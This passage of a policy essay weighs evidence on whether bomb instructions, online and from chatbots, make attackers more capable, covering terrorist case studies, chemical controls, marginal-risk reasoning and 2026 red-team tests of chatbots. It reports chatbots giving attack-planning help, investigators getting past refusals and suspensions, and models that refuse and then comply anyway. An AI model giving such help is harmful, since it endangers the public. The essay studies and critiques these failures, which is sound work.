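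Much of this material was old, copied from American army manuals, notes from Afghan training camps and the same English-language "cookbooks" that had worried the Senate. Volunteers with no experience repackaged it, sometimes adding serious errors that other readers failed to notice. By January 2007 Stenersen had found 27 instructional videos made wholly or partly by militant groups or their supporters, 23 of them about bombs and explosives. Twenty were much better than the rest, but al-Qaeda's supporters had borrowed these from other groups, 19 from Hizballah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, and one from the armed wing of Hamas. Even the good ones skipped steps that a beginner would need. One forum member complained that a video "does not explain a thing" and was meant for people with advanced skills.

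Stenersen also sorted 764 discussion threads from the training section of a popular jihadist forum. Explosives and conventional weapons were the most popular topics. But the section accounted for only about 4 percent of the forum's threads, its "trainers" seemed to have little experience, and many of its "trainees" looked like curious teenagers. Serious militants had good reason to stay away because they knew intelligence agencies were reading the forum. Stenersen concluded that the internet was a "resource bank" that sympathizers ran for each other. She noted that her colleague Petter Nesser, who had studied jihadist cells in Europe since the late 1990s, knew of only one cell that might have prepared entirely online.

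Stenersen could see only public websites, so she would have missed private chats and emails between a learner and a real expert. Her findings also predate *Inspire*, which tried much harder to make its instructions easy for beginners. Her later study of jihadist online courses, *'Bomb-making for Beginners'*, found few active participants but a large audience, which suggested demand for something better.

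Some officials thought the internet was already good enough to learn from. Mumford cites a senior police officer in Northern Ireland who warned in 2015 that dissident republicans were studying the bomb-making methods of the Taliban and Islamic State, mainly online. This was one officer's assessment, without published data, but it needn't contradict Kenney. The dissident groups grew out of a movement with decades of experience in making bombs, and a practiced bomb-maker may be able to learn from a description of someone else's technique that a beginner couldn't use.

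### Convicted terrorists and everyone else

The largest of these studies, *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017), covers 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in Britain or died carrying out an attack there between 1990 and 2014. The sample includes jihadists and the extreme right but leaves out Irish republicans, because news reports rarely mentioned what they did online. Two coders read everything they could find about each person, mostly press reports, and recorded whether that person had done certain things.

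Fifty-four percent had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they planned to do, rising to 76 percent among cases since 2012. About a third had prepared for an attack with online resources, which included bomb-making videos and manuals but also maps and advice on surveillance. One in ten had gone online to get past a particular obstacle. The 2007 plotters were in this last group, so they had looked for help with their bombs and apparently found some, but the London bombs still failed.

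The rise after 2012 is less alarming than it looks, because by then people were using the internet to learn about nearly everything. Gill and colleagues point out that the number of offenders had not risen substantially. An earlier study by two of them similarly concluded that terrorists who act alone had moved their learning online, but that the internet had not increased their number.

Among people who plotted an attack, those who chose a bomb were "3.34 times more likely" to have learned online than those who chose something else. The number is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the behavior is common. If 40 percent of the other plotters had learned online, for instance, an odds ratio of 3.34 would mean that 69 percent of the bombers had, or about 1.7 times the rate. The direction of the result makes sense, since some other weapons, such as knives, can be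 used without instructions.

More surprisingly, people who learned online had about four times the odds of face-to-face contact with fellow extremists compared with those who didn't. Plotters who had been to training camps were also more likely to have learned online. These findings fit poorly with the image of a solitary reader who relies only on online material, although such people exist. Those who acted alone were more likely to learn online than members of a cell, probably because they had nobody nearby to ask.

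Newer research has better sources for some of the same questions. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2022) used the prison and probation service's assessments of people convicted of extremist offenses in England and Wales. They found that people who had radicalized mainly online were the least successful attackers, and that the authorities had stopped most of their plots at the planning stage. The study is mainly about how people came to hold extreme views, so it offers only indirect evidence about how they learned to build a weapon.

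Like the Justice Department's case review, these studies leave out readers who never ended up in court. They miss people who found a manual baffling and gave up, or who quit after spending a month on it and producing nothing that worked.

A made-up example shows how much the record can overstate the success rate. Suppose 1,000 people read a manual and consider an attack. Of these, 900 never start, 80 try and quietly give up, 15 hurt themselves or get caught, and five set off a bomb. The record will contain only the last 20 people, 25 percent of whom succeeded. The actual success rate is 5 percent among those who tried and 0.5 percent among those who considered an attack.

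The record may also be distorted in the other direction. Police are better at catching careless people, so it may contain too many careless bombers and too few capable ones, who were never identified. Gill and colleagues also had to record an offender as not having learned online if no newspaper mentioned that he had, so the true share of online learners was probably higher than 54 percent. This complicates their finding that people who carried out lethal attacks were more likely to have learned online. Learning online may have helped them kill, but journalists and detectives also search a murderer's computer much more thoroughly than that of someone who sent money abroad.

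### From controlling texts to controlling chemicals

If instructions are widely available and many people who use them still fail, it makes sense to focus on the other things they need. Governments have gradually moved toward this approach. Europe went furthest by regulating precursors, the ordinary chemical products that can be misused to make explosives.

The first European Union regulation on explosives precursors took effect in September 2014. It barred shops from selling the general public certain chemicals above set strengths, though a member state could allow sales to people with a license, or in some cases to anyone who registered. Businesses also had to report suspicious purchases, large losses and thefts. The stricter version that replaced it in February 2021 ended the registration option, explicitly covered online marketplaces, and required sellers to check that customers who claimed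 to be buying for a business had one.

This last rule addresses a weakness that Anders Behring Breivik had exploited in Norway by setting up a farming business so that he could buy materials without arousing suspicion. He worked alone for months on a rented farm, using information he had found mostly online. In July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then 69 more in an attack on a youth camp. He is a more frightening example than Copeland of what a patient reader can do. The Norwegian security service had received his name months before the attacks on a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical dealer, but had not followed it up.

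American controls are patchier. Since 2003 federal law has required anyone who buys explosives to have a license or permit, but it places few limits on the sale of precursors to the public. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of the type of fertilizer used in the Oklahoma City bombing. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but never completed it. A separate program made high-risk chemical plants protect their stocks, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023. Investigators therefore depend heavily on sellers who volunteer information, as Aldawsari's supplier did.

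The effect of these measures is hard to judge. The European Commission concluded in 2017 that its first regulation had reduced the supply of precursors and led to more reports of suspicious purchases. Both results suggest that businesses were following the rules, but neither measures how many attacks were prevented. The terrorists who attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels in March 2016 still made explosives from a restricted chemical. Even a fall in bombings after a new rule wouldn't prove that the rule had worked, for the same reasons that national totals couldn't establish the effect of the internet.

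Experience in Northern Ireland suggests that how well controls on precursor chemicals work depends on who is trying to get around them. Britain restricted some fertilizers and other chemicals there in the early 1970s, but the Irish Republican Army's bomb-makers found ways around this and were building enormous bombs twenty years later. They belonged to an organization with money, workshops and people who understood what they were doing. An amateur who depends on one text is much worse placed when he can't get an ingredient it lists, because he doesn't know what he can safely change. If that is right, the controls work best against the kind of person the Senate was worried about.

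Controls can also help by making it more likely that someone will notice a plot. In 2004 staff at a London storage company became suspicious of a large quantity of fertilizer a customer was keeping there. They called the police, who secretly replaced it with something harmless and watched the group. Five men received life sentences in 2007. People can open a text file at home without alerting anyone, but to buy chemicals they usually have to deal with a shop, a delivery company or a landlord.

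### Why a few successes matter

A reader could reasonably conclude from these cases that Congress had spent four years on the wrong problem. Instructions were easy to get, but people were stopped because they lacked skill, nerve or materials, or because their neighbors noticed. This explanation fits Kenney's interviews, the forums Stenersen studied, and the failures at Columbine and in London. It also helps explain why bombings did not rise to match the spread of manuals to millions of people.

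Security officials have to weigh the same cases differently, because they are held responsible for the few attacks that succeed. In the made-up example above, if a clearer manual raised the success rate among those who tried from 5 to 10 percent, there would be ten bombings instead of five. Nine out of ten attempts would still fail, so anyone studying the cases would still find most of these people incompetent.

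Some of those who failed came close to succeeding. Neil Lewington, a British neo-Nazi who was fascinated by Copeland, owned a handbook with bomb-making plans. According to PinkNews' *Neo-Nazi obsessed with homophobic bomber jailed for six years* (2009), his lawyer called him a "silly, immature, alcoholic, dysfunctional twit". He may have been inept, but he was carrying two homemade bombs when police caught him, and they caught him only because he had abused a train conductor. Judges have also been reluctant to dismiss the danger from incompetent plotters. The Court of Appeal (2007) reduced the minimum sentence of Dhiren Barot, who had plotted mass murder in Britain, from 40 years to 30. His plan was defective, but the judges thought he might have carried it out and killed many people.

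Some attackers were lucky too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain's longest terror trial yields biggest success yet* reported that police watching the men with the fertilizer came across two others and did not pursue them. Those two were among the four who bombed London in July 2005.

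## The argument that the information is already available

Many of the people in these court files could probably have found their instructions in a library. Frank Tuerkheimer made that point at the Senate hearing in May 1995 by displaying a Department of Agriculture manual on removing tree stumps with explosives and a long encyclopedia entry on making explosives, according to the Los Angeles Times. He thought terrorists would prefer such sources because they might be traced on the internet.

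People now make the same argument about chatbots, with the search engine in the library's place. Courts use a cruder form of it when they ask only whether information is public, and some AI laws make exceptions for public information. Spelled out, the availability argument has five steps:

1. Equivalent information exists elsewhere.
2. People who would misuse it can find it there.
3. Restricting one source therefore prevents little harm.
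4. Restriction has costs.
5. Therefore nobody should restrict the source.

The argument that the information is already available is persuasive for a website in 1996 that hosted the same text file as hundreds of others, but less so when the source is better than the alternatives, when the reader is not very determined, or when a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

### Whether the other source is as good

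Volokh, a law professor who wanted the Constitution to protect most of this material, nevertheless thought restrictions might have some effect. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he expected copies of bomb-making instructions to remain available somewhere whatever the law did. But a bomber wants a manual he can trust, because an error could set off the bomb while he is working. An established group that publishes openly has more expertise than an unknown stranger, and its readers know where to find the genuine version and can compare notes on whether it works. If the law stops the group from publishing, the text may survive on a stranger's website, but with more errors and without the group's reputation to vouch for it. Volokh thought some criminals would then use worse information, while others would be scared into less dangerous crimes because they couldn't be sure the instructions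 were reliable.

That is reasoning, not measurement, though it fits the error-ridden manuals Stenersen found on jihadist websites.

A chatbot can give people help that documents don't, even when every fact in its answer is public. The tax code is free online, but people still pay accountants to learn which rules apply to them and what to do when a form makes no sense. A correct, tailored answer can spare the user the search and much of the judgment needed to sort good texts from bad.

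Defenders of the argument can reply that accurate texts are public too. Larabee found that textbooks and government guides were usually more accurate than the amateur manuals. Defenders can also say that someone who can't tell a sound manual from a dangerous one will have the same trouble with a chatbot's answers. This is a good reply while chatbots make frequent mistakes, but it gets weaker as they improve.

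Some information is not available elsewhere. Volokh's examples include computer passwords, the layout of a particular government building and the details of a new invention. Only a few people may know such things, so silencing those few can keep even professional criminals from learning them. The same would apply to a dangerous method that an AI system worked out and nobody had published.

### Who would keep looking

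Tuerkheimer was describing a careful terrorist who worries about leaving traces. The senators were also worried about 13-year-olds, who might read whatever appeared on the screen but never ask a librarian for a manual on blasting tree stumps. Even Breslin (2004), who argued in *Bomb Plans on the Internet* that the First Amendment should protect bomb designs, wrote that the internet had made them as easy to find as a stock quote or a baseball score. Volokh expected organized criminals to get reliable instructions regardless of the law, but thought a novice working alone might give up.

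Research on suicide prevention offers good evidence that small obstacles can matter. In 1998 Britain limited how many tablets of the painkiller paracetamol a shop could sell in one packet, though anyone who wanted more could walk to another shop. Keith Hawton and colleagues later estimated that over the next eleven years, deaths from paracetamol overdose were about 43 percent lower than expected from earlier trends. However, a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, whereas a bomber usually has to stay interested for days or weeks, so someone who abandons the idea after one refusal from a chatbot would probably have abandoned it later anyway.

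That is the best reply to the point about small obstacles, and it probably holds for most planned attacks. It is less convincing for accidents, because people can hurt themselves without weeks of determination, as the two boys in North Attleboro did when they burned themselves in a kitchen.

The size of the audience also matters. According to *Bomb recipes*, an online essay from the 1990s, the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that instructions on the internet were more dangerous than the same words spoken to a small group, because a mass audience was more likely to include someone who would act on them. *Bomb recipes* called this "preposterous", since it would protect speech only while few people heard it. That objection has some force against a rule about free speech, but Sunstein's arithmetic is right. If one person in a million would act on a text, an audience of a hundred almost certainly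 includes no such person, while an audience of five million includes about five.

Searching well also takes some knowledge. Bostrom describes an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough for someone with the right training to work out the rest without a blueprint. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough. The availability argument works best for blueprints, because one copy can replace another. It doesn't answer Bostrom's attention hazard, which concerns information that is already public. A chatbot that answers a vague question by naming the most promising method saves the user a search, even if all of that information is in a library.

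Suppressing information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Volokh suspected that the lawsuit over *Hit Man* had made the book easier to get, because Paladin no longer had much reason to stop people from copying it for free. He also expected protesters to post copies of whatever the government banned. A chatbot's refusal is less likely to have this effect, because it happens in private and there is no banned text to copy.

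### Marginal risk

In early 2024, a group of 25 researchers and policy specialists proposed a procedure for judging open-weight models by comparing them with existing sources. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), defined *marginal risk* as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Marginal risk is close to uplift, but it concerns harm to society as a whole, so it also depends on how well society can defend itself.

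In their procedure, the analyst first names a specific threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has. The analyst then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defenses exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the harm, and asks how easily new defenses could deal with the increase. Finally, the analyst states any assumptions and what remains uncertain. The group checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One contained a warning that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but such information was also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis might still be correct.

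They worked through two examples, with opposite results. For programs that automatically find security flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. That judgment was about the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about much more capable ones. For sexualized fake images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no skill make them, and there were already known victims. The availability argument would have given the wrong answer here because it depends only on whether something is possible elsewhere, not on how many people will do it.

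The strength of the argument depends largely on the baseline. For a website in 1995, the obvious baseline was a library, and for the first chatbots it was a search engine. More recently, some AI companies have begun comparing their models with competitors' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stated or implied such a comparison. Anthropic wrote in its policy at the time that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding only a small amount of risk. OpenAI's policy was similar, but OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change.

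Williams and colleagues argue that this reasoning holds in cases of misuse only if attackers know that the rival's model will help them, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely, because two models may have different strengths.

A larger problem remains even if all these conditions hold. Suppose a half-hearted searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding any one copy of a manual, independently of the others. With two copies online, his chance of finding at least one is 75 percent, and with three it is 87.5 percent. The tenth copy raises his chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. Each of the ten hosts can truthfully say that removing his copy alone would make almost no difference, yet together they have made it nearly certain that the searcher will find one.

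The same thing can happen with AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if companies measure each new model against the riskiest ones already available, every release may look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a rise in total danger harder to notice. The remedy would be to measure every model against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

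The argument also faces a moral objection. The online post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. Similarly, it would be odd to let an airline relax its safety checks because a competitor had crashed more planes, a comparison close to one that Williams and colleagues make.

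Still, a company that refuses to answer a question while every competitor answers it may lose customers and prevent almost nothing, so it cannot solve the problem alone. A law that binds all hosts or companies avoids this difficulty, but only as far as the law reaches. Congress could not reach foreign websites in 1995, and no government can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. The argument that the information is already available is therefore strongest once many copies exist. It can't justify publishing the first copy, which in the example above raised the searcher's chance from zero to 50 percent.

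A comparison on the day of release does not settle the matter either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people can later retrain an open-weight model in ways that weaken its protections. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### What lawful readers lose

Engineers and chemistry students need to know how explosives work, and detectives need to know how people misuse them. Volokh adds citizens who want to judge whether a government policy makes sense. An article on how to fool a fingerprint scanner can help a burglar, but it also shows why an office shouldn't rely on the scanner. Curious readers have a legitimate interest too, since the law protects reading for pleasure.

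Breslin thought bomb designs belonged with scientific writing, which American courts have usually protected. Restrictions might also spread to other subjects. *Bomb recipes* asked why a government that banned bomb instructions would not also ban books on illegal wiretapping, smoking marijuana, evading taxes or civil disobedience.

Restricting open-weight models has other drawbacks. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Scientists can examine the model's inner workings and repeat an old experiment on the same version. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave, including how they abuse each other.

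These losses are real, but they are hard to reconcile with the rest of the availability argument. If a criminal can easily find the same information elsewhere, so can a chemistry student, who then loses little when one source closes. A source so much better than the alternatives that losing it would hurt the student is probably better for the criminal too.

The best reply is that lawful readers far outnumber criminals. If a restriction delays each of a million people by one minute, they lose about 16,700 hours in total, or roughly eight years of full-time work. Some will give up on a legitimate question, while a determined criminal goes on to the next source. The restriction would not be worth this if it prevented almost no harm. But the burden on lawful readers depends heavily on the question. Many students are left without help if a chatbot refuses to explain why some chemicals are unstable.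 Very few people with a lawful purpose are affected if it refuses to explain how to hide a bomb inside a household object, the kind of instruction Feinstein complained about.

### Counting the expected harm

Whether it is worth preventing a little misuse depends on how harmful the misuse would be. Let *N* be the number of people who want to carry out a certain kind of attack in a given year. Let *u* be the uplift, or how much a source raises each person's chance of success, and let *D* be the average number of deaths in a successful attack. If all of these people use the source, the expected number of additional deaths is *N* × *u* × *D*.

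The table compares a homemade bomb with a weapon that could cause a pandemic. All the numbers are invented, and the uplift is the same for both weapons.

| | Homemade bomb | Weapon that could kill millions |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to attack, per year | 200 | 5 |
| Added chance of success for each | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Deaths per success | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected additional deaths per year | 6 | 50,000 |

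The second weapon attracts far fewer people, yet its expected toll is about 8,000 times higher. The two tolls would be equal only if the uplift for the deadlier weapon fell to roughly one chance in 830,000. The expected toll is also an average over many years. If nobody could succeed without the source, about 95 percent of years would still pass without an attack, so a run of years without one would be weak evidence that the source was safe.

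Uplift should be stated in absolute terms for the same reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The claim that a chatbot "doubles" an attacker's chance of success is not much use without the original chance and the number of people an attack would kill.

In practice the uplift probably won't be equal, because a low baseline leaves more room for improvement. Suppose that, for either weapon, an attacker with a workable method has a 10 percent chance of overcoming the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. If 90 percent of would-be bombers can already find a method, 9 percent of the whole group succeed. An adviser who gives everyone a workable method raises this by 1 percentage point, to 10 percent. If only 1 percent of those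 who want the deadlier weapon can find a method, 0.1 percent succeed, and the same adviser raises this by 9.9 points, to 10 percent.

The remaining steps are surely harder for the deadlier weapon, since they require materials and tacit knowledge that few people have. If the chance of completing them were one in a thousand, the perfect method would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. With the other numbers in the table, that would still be about 5,000 expected deaths a year.

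Volokh reached a similar position without the arithmetic. His proposed rule would protect most information that helps criminals, but not when someone tells it to a few people who are likely to use it for a crime, or when it has almost no lawful use. He also excluded information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it had valuable uses.

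But almost any guess about uplift looks alarming when multiplied by a million. When the judge in the *Progressive* case weighed his two possible mistakes in 1979, he feared that ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Breslin quotes him. He had a good idea of how many people a hydrogen bomb could kill, but very little evidence of how much an article would help anyone make one. The article appeared later that year, and nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from it. Building one requires rare materials and an enormous industrial effort, so the uplift for an ordinary reader was close to zero.

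*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes making such guesses more rigorous by first estimating the risk without AI, from historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, and then adding the effect of AI. There are decades of bombing cases to work from, but hardly any cases for a weapon that no amateur has ever used successfully, so that estimate has to rest largely on experts' judgment and on experiments that measure uplift directly.

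## Tests of what chatbots tell would-be attackers

The chatbot tests that make the news are usually *compliance tests*, in which someone sends a chatbot harmful requests and records whether it answers. These tests don't measure uplift, or whether the answers would make anyone more capable. DW noted in July 2026 that several news organizations had already run informal compliance tests. Three larger ones appeared that year.

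### Who asked, and how persistently

In the first test, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reported that they used the default free versions of ten popular chatbots between November 5 and December 11, 2025. Their 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. The chatbots gave 720 responses, an average of four per chatbot in each scenario. The boys the researchers posed as resembled the user senators had worried about in the 1990s, a boy who types a question and reads whatever comes back.

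The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, imitated a far more persistent attacker in a study requested by Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. That spring, investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid, and tried to obtain a plan. Every platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They ran the test only once per platform and did not disclose which platform had produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used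 to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran the least persistent of these tests. It asked 27 AI models single questions in English and did not follow up or try again after a refusal. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports the results of nearly 2,500 such questions, which covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse the group had listed. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the group's director, Hadley (2026), called every figure a lower bound because ordinary users often ask again after a refusal. By October the group had extended the benchmark to more than 130 models.

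| | CCDH and CNN | GAO | Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Ten free chatbots | Four most-used platforms | 27 models, 23 of them open-weight |
| Attempts | 720 responses | One plan from each platform | Nearly 2,500 single questions |
| Counted as help | "Actionable assistance" | Enough information to plan and carry out an attack | Usable help beyond an easy web search |
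| Judged by | The testers | Investigators, with outside experts | The testers |
| Compared with a search | No | No comparison described | Yes |
| Main result | Help in about 75% of responses | A plan from all four | Help in about a third of responses |

### What counted as help

The 75 percent in the CCDH and CNN test is an average over very different chatbots. Perplexity helped every time, and Meta AI helped in 97 percent of responses. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The chatbots discouraged violence in 12 percent of responses, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude did so in 76 percent of its responses. If all ten chatbots gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5 percent.

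"Actionable assistance" is a loose standard, because an answer can be actionable without telling the boy anything he couldn't have found with a map or a search engine. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* says the findings seem limited in scope and statistical rigor but are still worrying. The criticism is fair where the differences between chatbots are small. With about 72 responses each, Meta AI and Perplexity differ by only two answers. But the gap between Perplexity and Claude is much too large to be due to chance.

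GAO's standard was stricter. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad, and concluded that each platform had supplied enough to plan and carry out an attack. But they had to work out with the experts which parts they could safely check, and an expert who finds a plan sound is judging what a competent person could do with it. The doctor and the engineer behind the 2007 London car bombs had apparently found help online too, but it was not enough to make the bombs work.

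Four successes in four attempts is a small sample, but it is some evidence that persistent attempts often succeed. If attempts like these normally failed half the time, the chance of four successes would be one in 16. The test could not have ranked the platforms, even if GAO had named them, because they were given different tasks, such as planning a bombing or an attack on substations.

Tech Against Terrorism's main contribution is comparing models' answers with web search results. Its testers had software run searches equivalent to each question, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much further the model's answer went. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond what the searches found. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly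 available online, and nine of those models gave accurate operational detail. Accuracy matters because, as Hadley wrote, a confident answer that is nonsense gives an attacker no added help.

This answers the availability argument better than the other two tests do. But the organization that designed the test also made the comparison, and it compared only two texts, without requiring anyone to use them. Hadley also argues that small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long conversation, which is plausible, but a test made of single questions can't show it.

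The headline figure of a third is an average over models, most of them open-weight, and is not weighted by how many people use each one. It also includes two open-weight models whose safety training other people had already removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Without those two, the figure would be about 61 percent, assuming every model answered the same number of questions.

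Refusals are hard to count because in 15 percent of responses the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. A grader who read only the opening sentences would have reported a refusal rate of 72 percent. Explosives, the subject that had alarmed Congress in the 1990s, were among the better protected subjects. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about them, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

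Compliance also depended heavily on the purpose a user gave, ranging from 17 to 42 percent for requests with the same technical content. In a sense, the models were doing what Section 842(p) requires of a teacher, which is to take account of what the pupil says he intends. But the law deals with a pupil who admits to a violent plan, and a model that relies on the stated reason has no protection against a user who lies.

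For October, Tech Against Terrorism reported how many models failed instead of how many responses were harmful. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, which one headline rounded up to "almost two-thirds". A model failed if its overall score was below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The second condition is very demanding when there are hundreds of requests. If 200 of them concerned such subjects, a model with a 0.5 percent chance of fully answering each one would fail about 63 percent of the time.

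The strict rule makes sense when the worry is someone who can ask 200 times, because that person needs only one good answer. For the impulsive 13-year-old who asks once or twice, the share of harmful responses is more informative.

### What the companies replied

OpenAI called the CCDH and CNN study "flawed and misleading". OpenAI and Google pointed to newer models with better safety features, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, replied that its platform carries notices that all conversations are fictional. Like the line "solely for informative purposes" on 1990s postings, these notices are a weak defense, because they don't make accurate information any less useful to an attacker.

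The companies were more conciliatory toward GAO, perhaps because it reports to Congress. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) said they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the findings, acknowledged these assurances but said the technology "in its current state" could be dangerous.

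The point about newer versions applies to almost any published test of a chatbot. CCDH and CNN published their results in March 2026, about three months after their last tests, and GAO released its report on November 18, at least five months after its tests. Both therefore tested products that the companies had changed by the time the results came out. But a new version is not automatically safer, so somebody should test a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. A newer version also does not help people who used the old one while it was available.

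In response to the October benchmark, Meta said that its systems undergo rigorous safety testing and that its terms of service prohibit illegal or malicious use, according to Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. Such terms may give a company grounds to close an account, but they are unlikely to deter someone who is planning a murder.

### Demonstrating access, then and now

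Officials in the 1990s also showed that dangerous information was available. The Justice Department's committee found a website with more than 110 bomb-making texts, and Tuerkheimer brought a government manual on explosives to the Senate hearing. Like the chatbot tests, these demonstrations prove that people could get the information, but they don't measure harm. The investigators had no intention of building anything, and nobody counted any injuries or attacks that resulted.

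GAO's demonstration is stronger than the Justice Department's in one respect, because GAO had experts look at what the chatbots produced, while the Department declined to vouch for the texts it listed. The Department's older survey had the better baseline, because it covered printed sources as well as the internet. GAO's summary of its method is not enough to judge what the same investigators could have put together in 12 hours with a search engine, so the chatbots may have saved them weeks or only an afternoon.

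A single success in demonstrations like these proves that access is possible, but a failure would have proved only that these particular testers gave up. A tester who wants to show a danger can keep trying until he succeeds, and he runs no risk if a company suspends his account, whereas a real plotter might worry about who else had read the conversation.

Retellings left out some of that detail, as they had in the 1990s. The longer headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* adds the words "when asked to", which suggests that a simple request was enough, although GAO's investigators had run into safeguards on all four platforms. Hassan, who was about to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was already preparing hearings.

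A compliance test also misses chatbots that do harm without giving instructions, for instance by agreeing with an angry user that violence is justified. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand in 2019, tested 11 chatbots for this risk, according to *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026). *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that the foundation scores whole conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user, and checks AI graders' judgments against those of human experts.

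### A source that can refuse

Unlike a manual, a chatbot can refuse, and some refuse far more often than others. Claude and Perplexity were tested on the same 18 scenarios within the same five weeks and gave nearly opposite results. The difference must come mostly from how the companies built and ran them. CCDH took this as proof that effective safety measures exist, and its evidence on that point is good.

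Researchers can also retest a chatbot after its maker changes it. In principle this would settle the argument over newer versions, but these three tests have not done so yet. Tech Against Terrorism's headline figures for July and October can't be compared, because the first is a share of responses and the second a share of models. GAO withheld the details of its method to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. But publishing the questions would let a company train its chatbot to refuse those questions and little else.

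Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark also contains only harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to the chemistry student and the detective. To find out whether a company has made its chatbot better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones or just more likely to refuse, testers would have to ask it a similar number of legitimate questions on the same subjects.

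After a bad test result, a company can change the chatbot it runs, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have altered. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 in the October benchmark, while a version without its safety measures scored about 3. The score measures how willing a model is to help, and a small model that answers everything may still answer badly. In September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 pages offering uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Kitson, the group found no evidence that extremist organizations were using such tools, apart from one extremist chatbot.

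## Experiments on whether AI help makes people more capable

A chatbot that answers every question may still leave its user unable to do anything new. Researchers test whether AI help makes people more capable with an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have AI help with people who have only the baseline, usually a search engine.

### How an uplift trial works

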